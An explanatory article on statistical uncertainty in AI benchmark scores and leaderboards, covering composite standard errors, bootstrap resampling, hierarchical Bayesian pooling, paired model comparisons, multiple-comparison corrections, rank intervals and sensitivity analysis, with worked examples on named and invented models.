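People may disagree about an answer because more than one is reasonable. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that such tasks can have a limit on reliability that no model can exceed, however large it is. The limit is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y).

X is the prompt and Y is the output the user wants. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. A model receives only the prompt, so its answer can't contain more information about Y than the prompt does.

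Majumdar divides the shortfall from 1 into a part that more context could remove and a part that nothing could. For example, a model that doesn't know a company's house style can be given the style guide, but if two readers prefer different endings to a story, no extra information makes one ending correct.

R* is a share of uncertainty, not a maximum accuracy. Suppose there are eight equally likely outputs, and the prompt narrows them to two. Uncertainty falls from three bits to one, so R* is 2/3, but a model that has to match the one wanted output can be right only half the time. If the grader accepts either output, the model can score 100%. Having several good answers therefore doesn't by itself limit the score. For example, many different programs can solve the same coding problem, but Majumdar notes that the ceiling is still 1 if the grader accepts every program that passes the tests.

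As evidence, Majumdar compares public benchmarks in four fields. On most writing benchmarks, the best models have nearly equal scores well below the maximum. On mathematics benchmarks where the best models are equally close, their scores are nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but the best models could also be stuck at the same level because they share a weakness or because the graders are unreliable.

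A limit of this kind affects how to read a score like the 60% on TASTE. A model might be able to score higher than 77%, the rate at which researchers agree with each other. Suppose each pair has a majority view, and that an individual researcher and the benchmark's label each match it 87% of the time, independently. They would then agree with each other about 77% of the time, while a model that always picked the majority view would score 87%. Collecting more expert opinions on each pair could raise that maximum, because the labels would then match the majority view more often, but running the model again wouldn't.

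## Carrying the uncertainty into the composite

When a composite is a weighted average of task scores, S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, its variance is

Var(S) = Σ wᵢ² SEᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ).

Here SEᵢ is the standard error of the score on task i and eᵢ is the error in that score. The second sum covers each pair of tasks once. A covariance is positive if two scores tend to be too high together, and zero if their errors are unrelated.

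Model C scored 85, 72, 42 and 15 on tasks of 100 items each, so its standard errors are 3.57, 4.49, 4.94 and 3.57 points. With equal weights and unrelated errors, the standard error of its 53.5 average is

¼ × √(3.57² + 4.49² + 4.94² + 3.57²) = 2.1 points,

and the 95% interval runs from 49.4 to 57.6. The average is more precise than any of the four scores because a lucky set of items on one task often offsets an unlucky set on another.

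### When errors move together

These covariances differ from the correlations between tasks, though the two are easy to confuse. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that models' scores in different domains of MMLU had correlations between 0.489 and 0.991, with a median of 0.916. But however high the correlation between the history and law scores, their errors are unrelated if the evaluator drew the two sets of questions separately, because an unusually easy set of history questions doesn't make the law questions any easier.

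Errors in two scores can be correlated when both scores come from the same answers. The Intelligence Index, for example, uses one set of 3,000 responses for both an accuracy score and a score for avoiding made-up answers. Errors can also be correlated when tasks share source material or when tests run during the same server fault.

If every pair of C's task errors had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of its average would be 2.9 points instead of 2.1. At a correlation of 1 it would be 4.1, the average of the four standard errors, and combining tasks would add no precision. For k equally weighted tasks with equal standard errors, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of the composite by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, the same factor as for items in groups. A correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 1.3 with four tasks and by 5 with 41 tasks.

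### Fixed tasks or a sample of tasks

The 2.1 points measure how much C's average would vary with new items from the same four tasks. That figure suits a buyer whose work consists of those four kinds of task. Someone who quotes the 53.5 as C's ability at office work in general needs a different uncertainty figure, because the composite could have used other office tasks. This distinction resembles NIST's between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but it concerns whole tasks instead of items.

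If the k tasks are a random sample from a wider domain, the standard error of an equally weighted average is √(Var(s)/k), where Var(s) is the variance of the task scores, calculated with k − 1 in the denominator. C's four scores have a standard deviation of 31.4 points, so the standard error is 31.4/√4, or 15.7.

| What the 53.5 estimates | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| C's average on all items like those in T1 to T4 | 2.1 points | 49 to 58 |
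| C's average over a domain from which T1 to T4 are a random sample | 15.7 points | 4 to 103 |

The wider interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, because four scores give only a rough estimate of how much tasks vary. It covers nearly the whole scale, so on this view we can infer almost nothing about C's general ability from the data. More items wouldn't help, because even with unlimited items in each task, the standard error would still be about 15.5 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 40 tasks.

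The tasks may not be a random sample, however. *L2-Bench* (2026), a 1,000-item test of language teaching, explicitly bases its error bars on a "hypothetical super-population" of such items. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) cautions that the items in a released benchmark need not be a random sample of the population they represent. Random sampling is even harder to defend as an assumption for whole tasks, because evaluators pick them for their coverage, cost and difficulty.

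The invented tasks range from easy to very hard by design, but the 15.7-point standard error is calculated as if that spread arose by chance. Suppose instead that any replacement suite would also have one task at each level of difficulty, and that C's true scores on tasks of the same level have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error would then be about 3.3 points. An evaluator who wants to generalize beyond these tasks should therefore explain how someone would choose the next set.

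### Why a difference can be steadier than either average

A harder set of tasks lowers every model's average, so much of the uncertainty about tasks disappears when two models take the same ones:

Var(S_A − S_C) = Var(S_A) + Var(S_C) − 2 Cov(S_A, S_C).

A and C both took T1, T2 and T3. If those tasks are a random sample, A's average of 66.7 has a standard error of 14.5 points and C's 66.3 has one of 12.7. A's score minus C's is 5, −2 and −2 points on the three tasks, which averages 0.3 with a standard error of only 2.3. Ignoring the covariance between the two averages would give a standard error of 19.3 for the same difference.

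Even so, 2.3 is probably too low. If the two models' errors are independent, item sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of 3.5 points, and the three leads happen to be closer together than we would expect from an error that size. With so few tasks, it is safer to calculate both figures and use the larger.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes to real software projects, written by engineers who know the code. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 33.5% ± 3.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32.5% ± 3.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 3.5, or about ±2.9, which is narrower than the interval for either score and much narrower than the ±5.0 expected if the errors in the two scores were independent.

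Claude Opus 5.5 (67.3% ± 4.7) and GPT-6 Astra (63.7% ± 5.5) are harder to compare. The interval for their difference is about ±5.6, no narrower than the interval for either score, because the two models do poorly on different items. Their item scores correlate at only 0.42, and they differ by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 items.

### Three intervals for three questions

ExpertCrowd-SWE is a single task, but its results separate three kinds of uncertainty that are often conflated in composites. Each model attempted each item five times, and graders gave partial credit. Vrdoljak and colleagues report the following 95% intervals for Opus 5.5.

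| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How much would the score change with a different but equally reasonable set of items? | 67.3 ± 4.7 |
| How much would it change if the model attempted the same items again? | 67.3 ± 1.9 |
| How far ahead of GPT-6 Astra is it on these items? | 3.6, from −1.4 to 9.7 |

The first two intervals come from standard errors, and the third from a bootstrap with 2,000 resamples of the items. Across all seven models, the intervals for a different set of items range from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points, and those for new runs from ±0.4 to ±1.9. As with MARCA's error bars, the run-to-run interval alone would make the scores look far too precise as estimates of general coding skill.

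The ±0.4 is for Claude Fable 5.1, which has the least consistent results on individual items. Its runs on the same item have an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that this variation averages out over the items, but averaging 500 runs that vary this much should still leave an interval of about ±1.5. The published interval was calculated from only five overall scores, one for each round of runs, and these were probably closer together than usual by chance.

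The wider intervals may also be too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 100 items were independent. Only 17 engineers wrote the items, and one engineer's items may suit the same model. Vrdoljak and colleagues also selected the items to be difficult for current models, so the items are not a random sample of software work.

Two tasks with equal scores can need different changes to make those scores more precise. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. The models were more consistent from run to run on word problems about simple tables, but their results differed more between questions. The reverse was true when they judged whether logical statements were valid. Repeating the runs would therefore improve precision more for the logic score, and adding questions would improve it more for the table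 score.

### An upper bound for the Intelligence Index

A composite's published weights and item counts are enough to calculate an upper bound on its sampling error. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives both for version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. For scores between 0 and 1, the variance between items is largest, at ¼, when half the items score 1 and the rest score 0. The standard error of a task with n items is therefore at most 50/√n points on a 100-point scale.

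| Task | Items | Weight | Standard error at 50% | Share of the index's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 6.0 | 27% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 10% | 7.9 | 21% |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 15% | 5.2 | 21% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 4.4 | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 6.2 | 13% |
| The other four tasks together | 4,757 | 35% | | 4% |

Multiplying each standard error by its weight, squaring the products, adding them up and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the index, or a margin of ±3.4 points at 95%. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one point on the index, which is well inside that margin, though calculating an interval for the lead itself would require results for each item.

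Five tasks with 399 items in total account for 96% of the variance. Doubling the 40 problems in CritPt would reduce the standard error from 1.7 to 1.6 points, while doubling the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience would barely change it.

For most models the real item-sampling error is probably smaller, because their scores are not all near 50% and several tasks average three or five runs per item. If a model had an even chance on every item in every run, those repeats would lower the figure to 1.2 points. But the calculation assumes that items and tasks are independent. AA-Briefcase's 91 assignments belong to four projects and share files within each project, so the error on that task could be larger than the table shows.

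The bound is also approximate because the AA-Briefcase score is a rescaled Elo rating, not a share of correct answers. Treating it as 91 right-or-wrong items gives a standard error of 5.2 points on the task's 100-point scale, which is probably too high. If each assignment were one contest against an equal opponent, the standard error would be about 36 Elo points, or 1.8 points on the same scale. Even if AA-Briefcase had no error, the bound for the whole index would still be 1.5 points.

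The publisher's own intervals for this task are much narrower. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* gives most leading models about ±10 Elo points, without stating a confidence level. That contributes less than ±0.1 points to the index. If ±10 is a 95% interval on the usual Elo scale, that precision would require about 4,600 independent contests between equal opponents. Because the task has only 91 assignments, the interval probably reflects the number of comparisons between submissions and omits the uncertainty from the choice of assignments.

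None of these figures accounts for the choice of tasks. The four category scores that Raschka lists for Mistral Large 4 have a standard deviation of 12.5 points. If the four categories were a random sample of everything a model might do, the standard error of the model's average of 26 would be 6.2 points. Artificial Analysis chose the categories deliberately, so 6.2 points isn't an error bar for the index, but the wide spread between categories is a reason not to use the index to predict how the model would do at other kinds of work.

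### Resampling tasks, items and runs

The variance formula works for weighted averages. For a geometric mean, or a composite that rescales its scores, a bootstrap is easier. One that covers all three levels works as follows:

1. Draw as many tasks as the suite contains, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all. If the weights are unequal, rescale those of the drawn tasks to add up to 1.
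2. From each drawn task, draw as many items as it contains, again with replacement. If the items come in groups, draw whole groups.
3. For each drawn item, draw as many runs as the model made, with replacement.
4. Average the runs for each item and the items for each task, then apply the full aggregation rule, including any normalization.
5. Repeat the process several thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting composites estimates the standard error, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval.

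To compare two models, the evaluator draws one set of tasks and items for both in each round but draws each model's runs separately. Harder tasks and items tend to lower both models' averages together, so the difference between the averages varies less than either average does.

The target quantity determines which steps to use. Skipping step 1 treats the tasks as fixed, which gives 2.1 points on C's results, the same as the formula. Skipping steps 1 and 2 leaves only the variation between runs.

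Using every step can make the standard error too large, because the spread between items already includes some of the noise between runs. In the earlier example where A answered each item in T2 five times, resampling both items and runs gives a standard error of 3.8 points, slightly above the correct 3.6. Averaging each item's runs before resampling avoids this.

A bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of tasks either. Four tasks allow only 35 different selections, and resampling so few tasks underestimates the spread. For C, the bootstrap gives a standard error of about 13.7 points, compared with 15.7 from the formula.

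Most published work on this concerns one benchmark at a time. *SOTA or Luck?* uses 5,000 resamples per benchmark to measure uncertainty from the choice of items. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also analyzes a single benchmark and leaves combining several to future work.

### Sharing information between tasks

A hierarchical Bayesian model can treat tasks the way it treats groups of items, so that a task with few items borrows information from the others. In the simplest version, the estimate for a task is

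b × its own score + (1 − b) × the group average, where b = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true scores within the group. Statisticians call this method *partial pooling* because it is a compromise between treating each task separately and treating them all as one.

Suppose C averages 60% on a group of coding tasks whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and it gets 8 of 10 items right on a new task. The standard error of that 80% is 12.6 points, so b is 0.38 and the pooled estimate is 68%. If C had got 800 of 1,000 items right, b would be 0.98 and the estimate would be almost 80%. Scores in different MMLU domains are highly correlated, which suggests that pooling will help if the tasks in the group are related.

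*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) applies this idea to the log-odds of success, estimates τ from the data, and demonstrates the method on three sets of results.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. HiBayES estimates its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% credible interval 44 to 49) and 84% on reasoning (83 to 85). A plain average over all the items would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES instead estimates overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to include both domain estimates.

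A weighted average with 50% on each domain also gives 66%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points if the two domains are treated as fixed. HiBayES gives a far wider overall interval, mostly because it treats the domains as a sample from a larger population and so estimates a different quantity.

Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare bars of one standard error with Bayesian 95% intervals. The conventional bars for the two domains nearly match the Bayesian ones when extended to 1.96 standard errors. Partial pooling makes little difference with thousands of items.

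Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were tested on two coding tasks and two reasoning tasks. The hierarchical model gave much the same differences as conventional statistical tests, with GPT-4o ahead on one coding task and one reasoning task. Its practical advantage here is that it estimates scores for models, domains and tasks in one calculation and can include a third model without a new method.

One example tests four models as agents on GAIA, whose 165 items require tool use. o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview made 11,650 attempts in total, in some cases at several levels of reasoning effort. On most items a model either always succeeded or always failed, and a statistical model that allowed for this pattern predicted the data better than one that didn't. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on easy and medium items, but didn't clearly help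 o1 on hard ones. This is the most persuasive of the three examples because it separates the effects of effort, difficulty and individual items, which a single average would mix together.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Their examples are too large to test that claim. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped items are better evidence.

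The method takes more work than applying a formula. Luettgau and colleagues rate it as moderately difficult to set up and interpret, and highly demanding to check. The evaluator has to specify the structure of the data, choose priors and confirm that the software's random draws give a stable answer. The usual setup runs four sequences of draws, each with 2,000 warm-up draws and another 2,000 to 4,000 for the estimates.

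Priors can also matter a lot when data are scarce. In the two-domain example, the prior for the spread between domains is centered on small values, equivalent to about 2.5 percentage points or less for scores near 50%, but the domains were 37 points apart. Thousands of items outweighed the prior. With 20 items per domain, it would have pulled the estimates much closer together. An evaluator with only four tasks, as C had, should therefore fit the model with several plausible priors for the spread before relying on its interval.

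## Deciding whether one model ranks above another

Two models' 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is larger than chance would readily explain, so the many readers who treat overlapping error bars as a tie are mistaken.

Two models' scores can differ significantly even if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Suppose one model scores 60 and another 63, each with a standard error of 1 point. Their intervals run from 58 to 62 and from 61 to 65. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points, so the gap is 2.1 standard errors. Two equal models would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so this difference is significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 5.8 and excludes zero.

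Readers can still settle some comparisons by looking at the error bars. If the errors are independent, a gap smaller than the wider of the two 95% margins isn't significant, while a gap larger than both margins added together is. A gap between those two limits needs a calculation. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) called Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 effectively tied on AA-Briefcase, with Elo ratings of 1,694 and 1,685. If their margins were about ±10, as they are for most leading models on version 1.1 of that task, the 9-point gap was smaller than either margin, so the description was fair.

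This shortcut fails if the bars are not 95% intervals. Epoch AI's charts for single benchmarks show one standard error either side of the score. Two such bars of equal length stop overlapping when the gap between the scores reaches 1.4 standard errors of the difference. Two equally good models would have a gap larger than that about 16% of the time.

### Comparing two models on the same items

B's 5-point average lead over A on T2 and T3 has a standard error of 4.7 points if the errors are independent. A paired comparison accounts for how the same items tend to be hard for both models. Suppose the item-level results are as follows.

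| | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 63 | 30 |
| Only B right | 12 | 15 |
| Only A right | 7 | 10 |
| Neither right | 18 | 45 |

Each item now gives a difference of 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these differences is the share of items on which the models differ, minus the square of the gap. That is 0.19 − 0.05² = 0.1875 on T2 and 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475 on T3. The standard error of B's average lead is therefore

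½ × √(0.1875/100 + 0.2475/100) = 3.3 points.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 11.5, which includes zero, so the order of A and B is unsettled. A rougher check gives the same answer. The models differ on 44 of the 200 items, and B is right on 27 of those. A fair coin tossed 44 times would give a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time.

In this example, the correlation between the two models' item results is about 0.5. If it were 0.8, the standard error would be about 2.1 points and the same 5-point lead would be significant. Readers need the item results to calculate this correlation, so they can't make the most precise comparison when evaluators publish only average scores.

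If each task had 400 items and the results followed the same pattern, the standard error would fall to about 1.65 points. The interval would then run from 1.8 to 8.2, and B would clearly rank above A on these two kinds of task.

With repeated runs or grouped items, the same methods apply as for a single model's score, using the differences in place of the scores.

### How many items a comparison needs

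An evaluator can calculate in advance how many items are needed to detect a gap of a given size. Let δ be the true gap, ω² the variance of the item differences and n the number of items. The standard error is then ω/√n.

1. The observed gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
2. Observed gaps scatter around δ. If δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all tests would miss it.
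3. For 80% of tests to detect the gap, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center.

So δ must equal 2.8ω/√n, which rearranges to

n = 7.85 × ω² / δ².

For A and B, the average ω² over the two tasks is 0.2175. Detecting a true lead of 5 points takes 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.05², or about 680 items, split equally between T2 and T3. With the 200 items A and B took, the test would detect such a lead only about a third of the time, so finding no significant difference is poor evidence that the two models are equally good.

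| True gap | Items needed if both models take the same ones | Items needed per model if they take different ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 170 | 350 |
| 5 points | 680 | 1,400 |
| 3 points | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| 2 points | 4,300 | 8,700 |
| 1 point | 17,000 | 35,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. Before seeing the results, the evaluator should set δ to the smallest gap that would affect a decision, since an observed lead may be large only by luck.

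The current leading models often score too close together for the tests to rank them reliably. On the 100 items of ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus 5.5 scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, with a margin of error of about ±5.6 points. If the true lead is 3.6 points, a test would need about 500 such items to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Opus 5.5's one-point lead on the Intelligence Index is even harder to detect. Each model's score has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. If the errors correlate at 0.42, as the two models' item scores did on ExpertCrowd-SWE, the difference has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Detecting a true one-point lead requires a standard error of 0.36 points, which could take about 26 times as many items in every task. It would be more practical to accept that the index can't separate the two models.

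### Comparing many models at once

A 5% error rate applies to each comparison separately, and a leaderboard of 20 models has 190 possible pairs. If all 20 models were equally capable, about 9.5 of those pairs would, on average, still show a significant difference. The best and worst scores would typically be 3.7 standard errors apart, and the top score would typically be nearly two standard errors above that model's true value.

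The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models for use in German public administration. Those make 741 pairs, so if the models were equal, we would expect about 37 false differences on any one criterion. Neighboring models are the hardest to tell apart. If 39 models were spread evenly over 38 points, each would be one point from the next, and the rule above would require thousands of items to separate them.

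The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of comparisons. With 190 pairs, a gap must exceed 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. For two scores with standard errors of 1 point, the required gap rises from 2.8 points to 5.2. Holm's correction is never stricter than Bonferroni's and usually finds more differences. It tests the comparison with the strongest evidence at 5%/190, the next at 5%/189, and so on until a comparison fails. Both corrections keep the chance of even one false difference at or below 5%.

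How many comparisons to count depends on the question. A buyer who decided in advance to compare two particular models needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who wants to know which of 19 rivals differ from the model they already use is making 19 comparisons. A journalist who picks the most striking gap in the table and then tests it has in effect made all 190 comparisons, even if the article mentions only one.

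The same problem arises when two models are compared in many fields. If they were equal in all ten fields, separate tests would still have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Luettgau and colleagues warn that analysing each field independently leads to overstated claims, such as that one model is better at reasoning and the other at coding. Partial pooling in a hierarchical model reduces this risk.

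### From pairs to ranks

An evaluator can build each model's rank interval from these pairwise results. *Inference for Ranks* (Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm, 2024) develops a general method and applies it to income mobility across neighborhoods and school results across countries. For AI models, with 1 as the best rank, the method works as follows.

1. Calculate the difference between the model and each of its rivals, with a standard error that takes shared items into account.
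2. Build an interval for each difference, wide enough that all of them together contain the true differences 95% of the time. A bootstrap can find the necessary width.
3. Count the rivals that are clearly better, meaning that the whole interval favors the rival. The model's best possible rank is that number plus 1.
4. Count the rivals that are clearly worse. The model's worst possible rank is the total number of models minus that number.

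Four of the models from ExpertCrowd-SWE are Opus 5.5 (67.3), GPT-6 Astra (63.7), Qwen 3.8 Max (33.5) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (32.5). The interval for the difference between Opus and Astra includes zero, and so does the interval for the difference between Qwen and DeepSeek. All the other gaps are at least 30 points, far too large to be due to chance. Of the other three models, none is clearly better than Astra and two are clearly worse, so Astra's rank interval is 1 to 2. Opus has the same interval, and Qwen and DeepSeek each have 3 to 4. The invented models A, B and C all have a rank interval of 1 to 3, because none of the gaps between them is significant.

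The four real models fall into two *tiers*, groups whose members can't be told apart, but models often don't divide so neatly. Suppose X scores 66, Y 63 and Z 60, and a gap has to exceed 4 points to count. Y can't be told apart from X or Z, but X is clearly better than Z. A strict definition, which requires every model in one tier to be clearly better than every model in the next, puts all three in a single tier and hides the difference between X and Z. A looser definition, which groups the leader with every model that can't be told apart from it, puts Z a tier below Y without good evidence. Rank intervals avoid both problems by giving X a rank of 1 to 2, Y 1 to 3 and Z 2 to 3.

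Rank intervals usually widen as a leaderboard grows, partly because more comparisons require a stricter correction. Holm's correction limits this effect when the new models are weak, because the obvious differences are tested first and, once found significant, no longer make the correction stricter for the close ones.

### What the ranking is supposed to generalize to

The choice of standard error can matter more than the choice of correction. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini built rank intervals for 15 models on MMLU. They used 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and asked each question with 100 prompt wordings, which gave 570,000 answers per model. They compared the same average scores in three ways, changing only what counted as one observation.

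| One observation | Number of observations | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 570,000 | One rank per model |
| A prompt wording's average over all questions | 100 | Nearly the same |
| A subject's average over all questions and wordings | 57 | Overlapping, with three models that could be fourth |

The ranking looks certain in the first analysis, which treats 100 answers to the same question as unrelated and supports conclusions only about these questions and prompts. The third treats the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, which is closer to what people mean when they call one model more knowledgeable than another. It gives less certain ranks partly because models' relative strengths vary more between subjects than between prompt wordings. Having fewer observations can't be the only reason, since a random subset of 57 wordings still gave stable ranks.

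Neuhof and Benjamini also compared the models on individual subjects. In clinical knowledge, the models formed several distinct groups, but in virology almost all of them were indistinguishable. By their definition, 27 of the 57 subjects did little or nothing to separate the models. Dropping such subjects can make a ranking easier to interpret, but choosing them from the same data adds another chance of error. They therefore allocated 30% of the permitted 5% error rate to choosing the subjects and the rest to ranking the models.

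Each of the main intervals covers its model's true rank 95% of the time, but the chance that all 15 are right together can be lower. Someone who picks a model because of its rank needs intervals that are all right together 95% of the time. These intervals are wider because they correct for all 210 one-sided comparisons among the 15 models.

A difference can also be real but too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini tested whether one model was better by more than 2 percentage points, rather than better at all, the rank intervals overlapped even in the analysis with 570,000 observations. A buyer can use the same test with whatever margin would justify the cost of switching.

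These findings come from multiple-choice questions, where a prompt's wording may matter less than in long tasks with tools. The 57 subjects also aren't a random sample of human knowledge. The comparison still shows that the same scores can make a ranking nearly certain for one target quantity and leave it unsettled for another.

### The probability that one model is better

A Bayesian analysis directly estimates the probability that one model is better than the other, given the data and the assumptions. For the ECI, each random draw from the fit contains a capability for every model, so the probability is the share of draws in which the first model is ahead. This share already accounts for errors that affect both models. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) lists such direct comparison as one of the new method's benefits.

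Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, 72% means that the estimated lead is only about 0.6 of its standard error, whereas a result that is just significant at the 5% level corresponds to a probability of 97.5%. Opus 5.5 is a point ahead of Astra on the Intelligence Index, so the two composites rank these models in opposite orders, and there is no strong evidence for either order.

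Probabilities are more useful than significance tests when someone has to choose. If every size of lead is equally plausible beforehand, the paired results for A and B give a probability of about 94% that B is better on the two shared tasks. That is too low to announce that B has won, but a buyer who can get either model at the same price should choose B. A buyer who would have to pay to switch from A needs to know the probability that B is better by enough to justify the cost.

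Whether Bayesian probabilities need correction for multiple comparisons depends on the prior. The Epoch AI method gives capabilities a flat prior, which does not pull extreme estimates toward the average. Suppose again that 20 models are equally capable and that their scores have independent errors. With a flat prior, the probability that the top scorer is better than the bottom one would typically be above 99%. A hierarchical prior would lower this probability because it uses the data to estimate how much the models really differ.

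The probability also depends on technical choices in the fit, and a figure like 72% doesn't include uncertainty about them. For example, the ECI's formula can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so the software replaces it with 99.9%. On a 100-item test, one more correct answer can therefore raise a model's log-odds from 4.6 (for 99%) to 6.9. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies this replacement as a choice that affects the index.

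### Recent leads on the ECI

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place among the 198 models on the ECI, scoring 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. The news site ProPakistani described this as beating OpenAI's model. A later table from Epoch AI, made before the switch to the Bayesian method, gives slightly different scores with 90% intervals. The last column below is calculated from those intervals, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

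| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Fable 5's lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 | 1.6 |
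| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 | 2.1 |

Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro is less than a third of the lead's standard error, so the probability that Fable 5 is more capable is only about 61%. Without correcting for multiple comparisons, Fable 5's rank among the models released by August 2 could be anywhere from 1 to 7. With a correction, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 would also be too close to Fable 5 to rank above or below it.

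These calculations probably overstate the uncertainty somewhat. All ECI scores are measured relative to the same two anchor models, so errors in the length of the scale move the leading models up or down together. But for Fable 5's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro to be clear even at the 90% level, the errors in the two models' scores would need a correlation of about 0.97. Saying that Fable 5 joined the leading group is safer than saying that it overtook GPT-5.5 Pro.

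The evidence that Fable 5.2 set a record is stronger. Bogaart and colleagues report that it scored 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, above the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. If both scores have standard errors of about 2 points, like Fable 5's, and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the lead is roughly −0.5 to 10.5 points, and the probability that Fable 5.2 is more capable is about 96%. The lead would be more certain if the two scores share errors from the scale, and less certain if Fable 5.2 has less complete test results because it is new.

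A model's score can change over time by more than the gap between two models, so an old score for one model shouldn't be compared with a new score for another. Astra had 166 points, two more than Fable 5.1, when Jaeho Lee wrote *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November it had 169. The new method changed the stronger models' scores by only about 1 point on average, so some of Astra's rise may come from new benchmark results.

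A model that leads on the general scale may still be worse at a particular job. Astra is almost certainly ahead of Fable 5.1 on that scale, but Lee gives Fable 5.1 the higher score in software engineering, 167 to 164. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

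## Testing whether the ranking survives other reasonable choices

A rank interval allows for chance, but it is calculated for one particular choice of tasks, weights and curves. A *sensitivity analysis* recalculates the ranking under other reasonable choices to see whether the order changes.

### The procedure

1. List the choices behind the result and the reasonable alternatives to each. They usually concern which tasks to include, how to weight and normalize them, which aggregation rule or statistical model to use, and how to handle missing scores.
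2. Remove any alternative that changes the target quantity.
3. Recalculate the ranking with one choice changed at a time, and then with several changed together.
4. For each pair of models, report the share of versions that keep the order and name the choices that reverse it.

It is best to list the alternative choices before seeing any scores, because an evaluator who knows the result can pick alternatives that support it.

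The second step is easy to overlook. For example, Lee reported that Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra in software, but that doesn't make Astra's general lead fragile, because an index of software skill measures something different from a general index.

An evaluator can check whether a model's lead depends on a single task by recomputing the ranking with each task left out in turn, which is called a *leave-one-out* test. If two tasks are near-duplicates, the evaluator should drop them together, because if only one is dropped, the other still affects the ranking in much the same way.

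Weights are harder to test because there are infinitely many possible sets of them. Analysts usually draw thousands of sets at random and count how often each model ranks first. Drawing a number for each task from an exponential distribution, then dividing each number by their sum, makes every set of weights equally likely.

### B against C

In the invented data, B has no score on T1. If it scored 76 there, just above its 75 on T2, C would lead by 9 points on T1, while B leads by 3, 3 and 5 on the other tasks.

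| Version | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, all four tasks | 54.0 | 53.5 | B |
| Without T1 | 46.7 | 43.0 | B |
| Without T2 | 47.0 | 47.3 | C |
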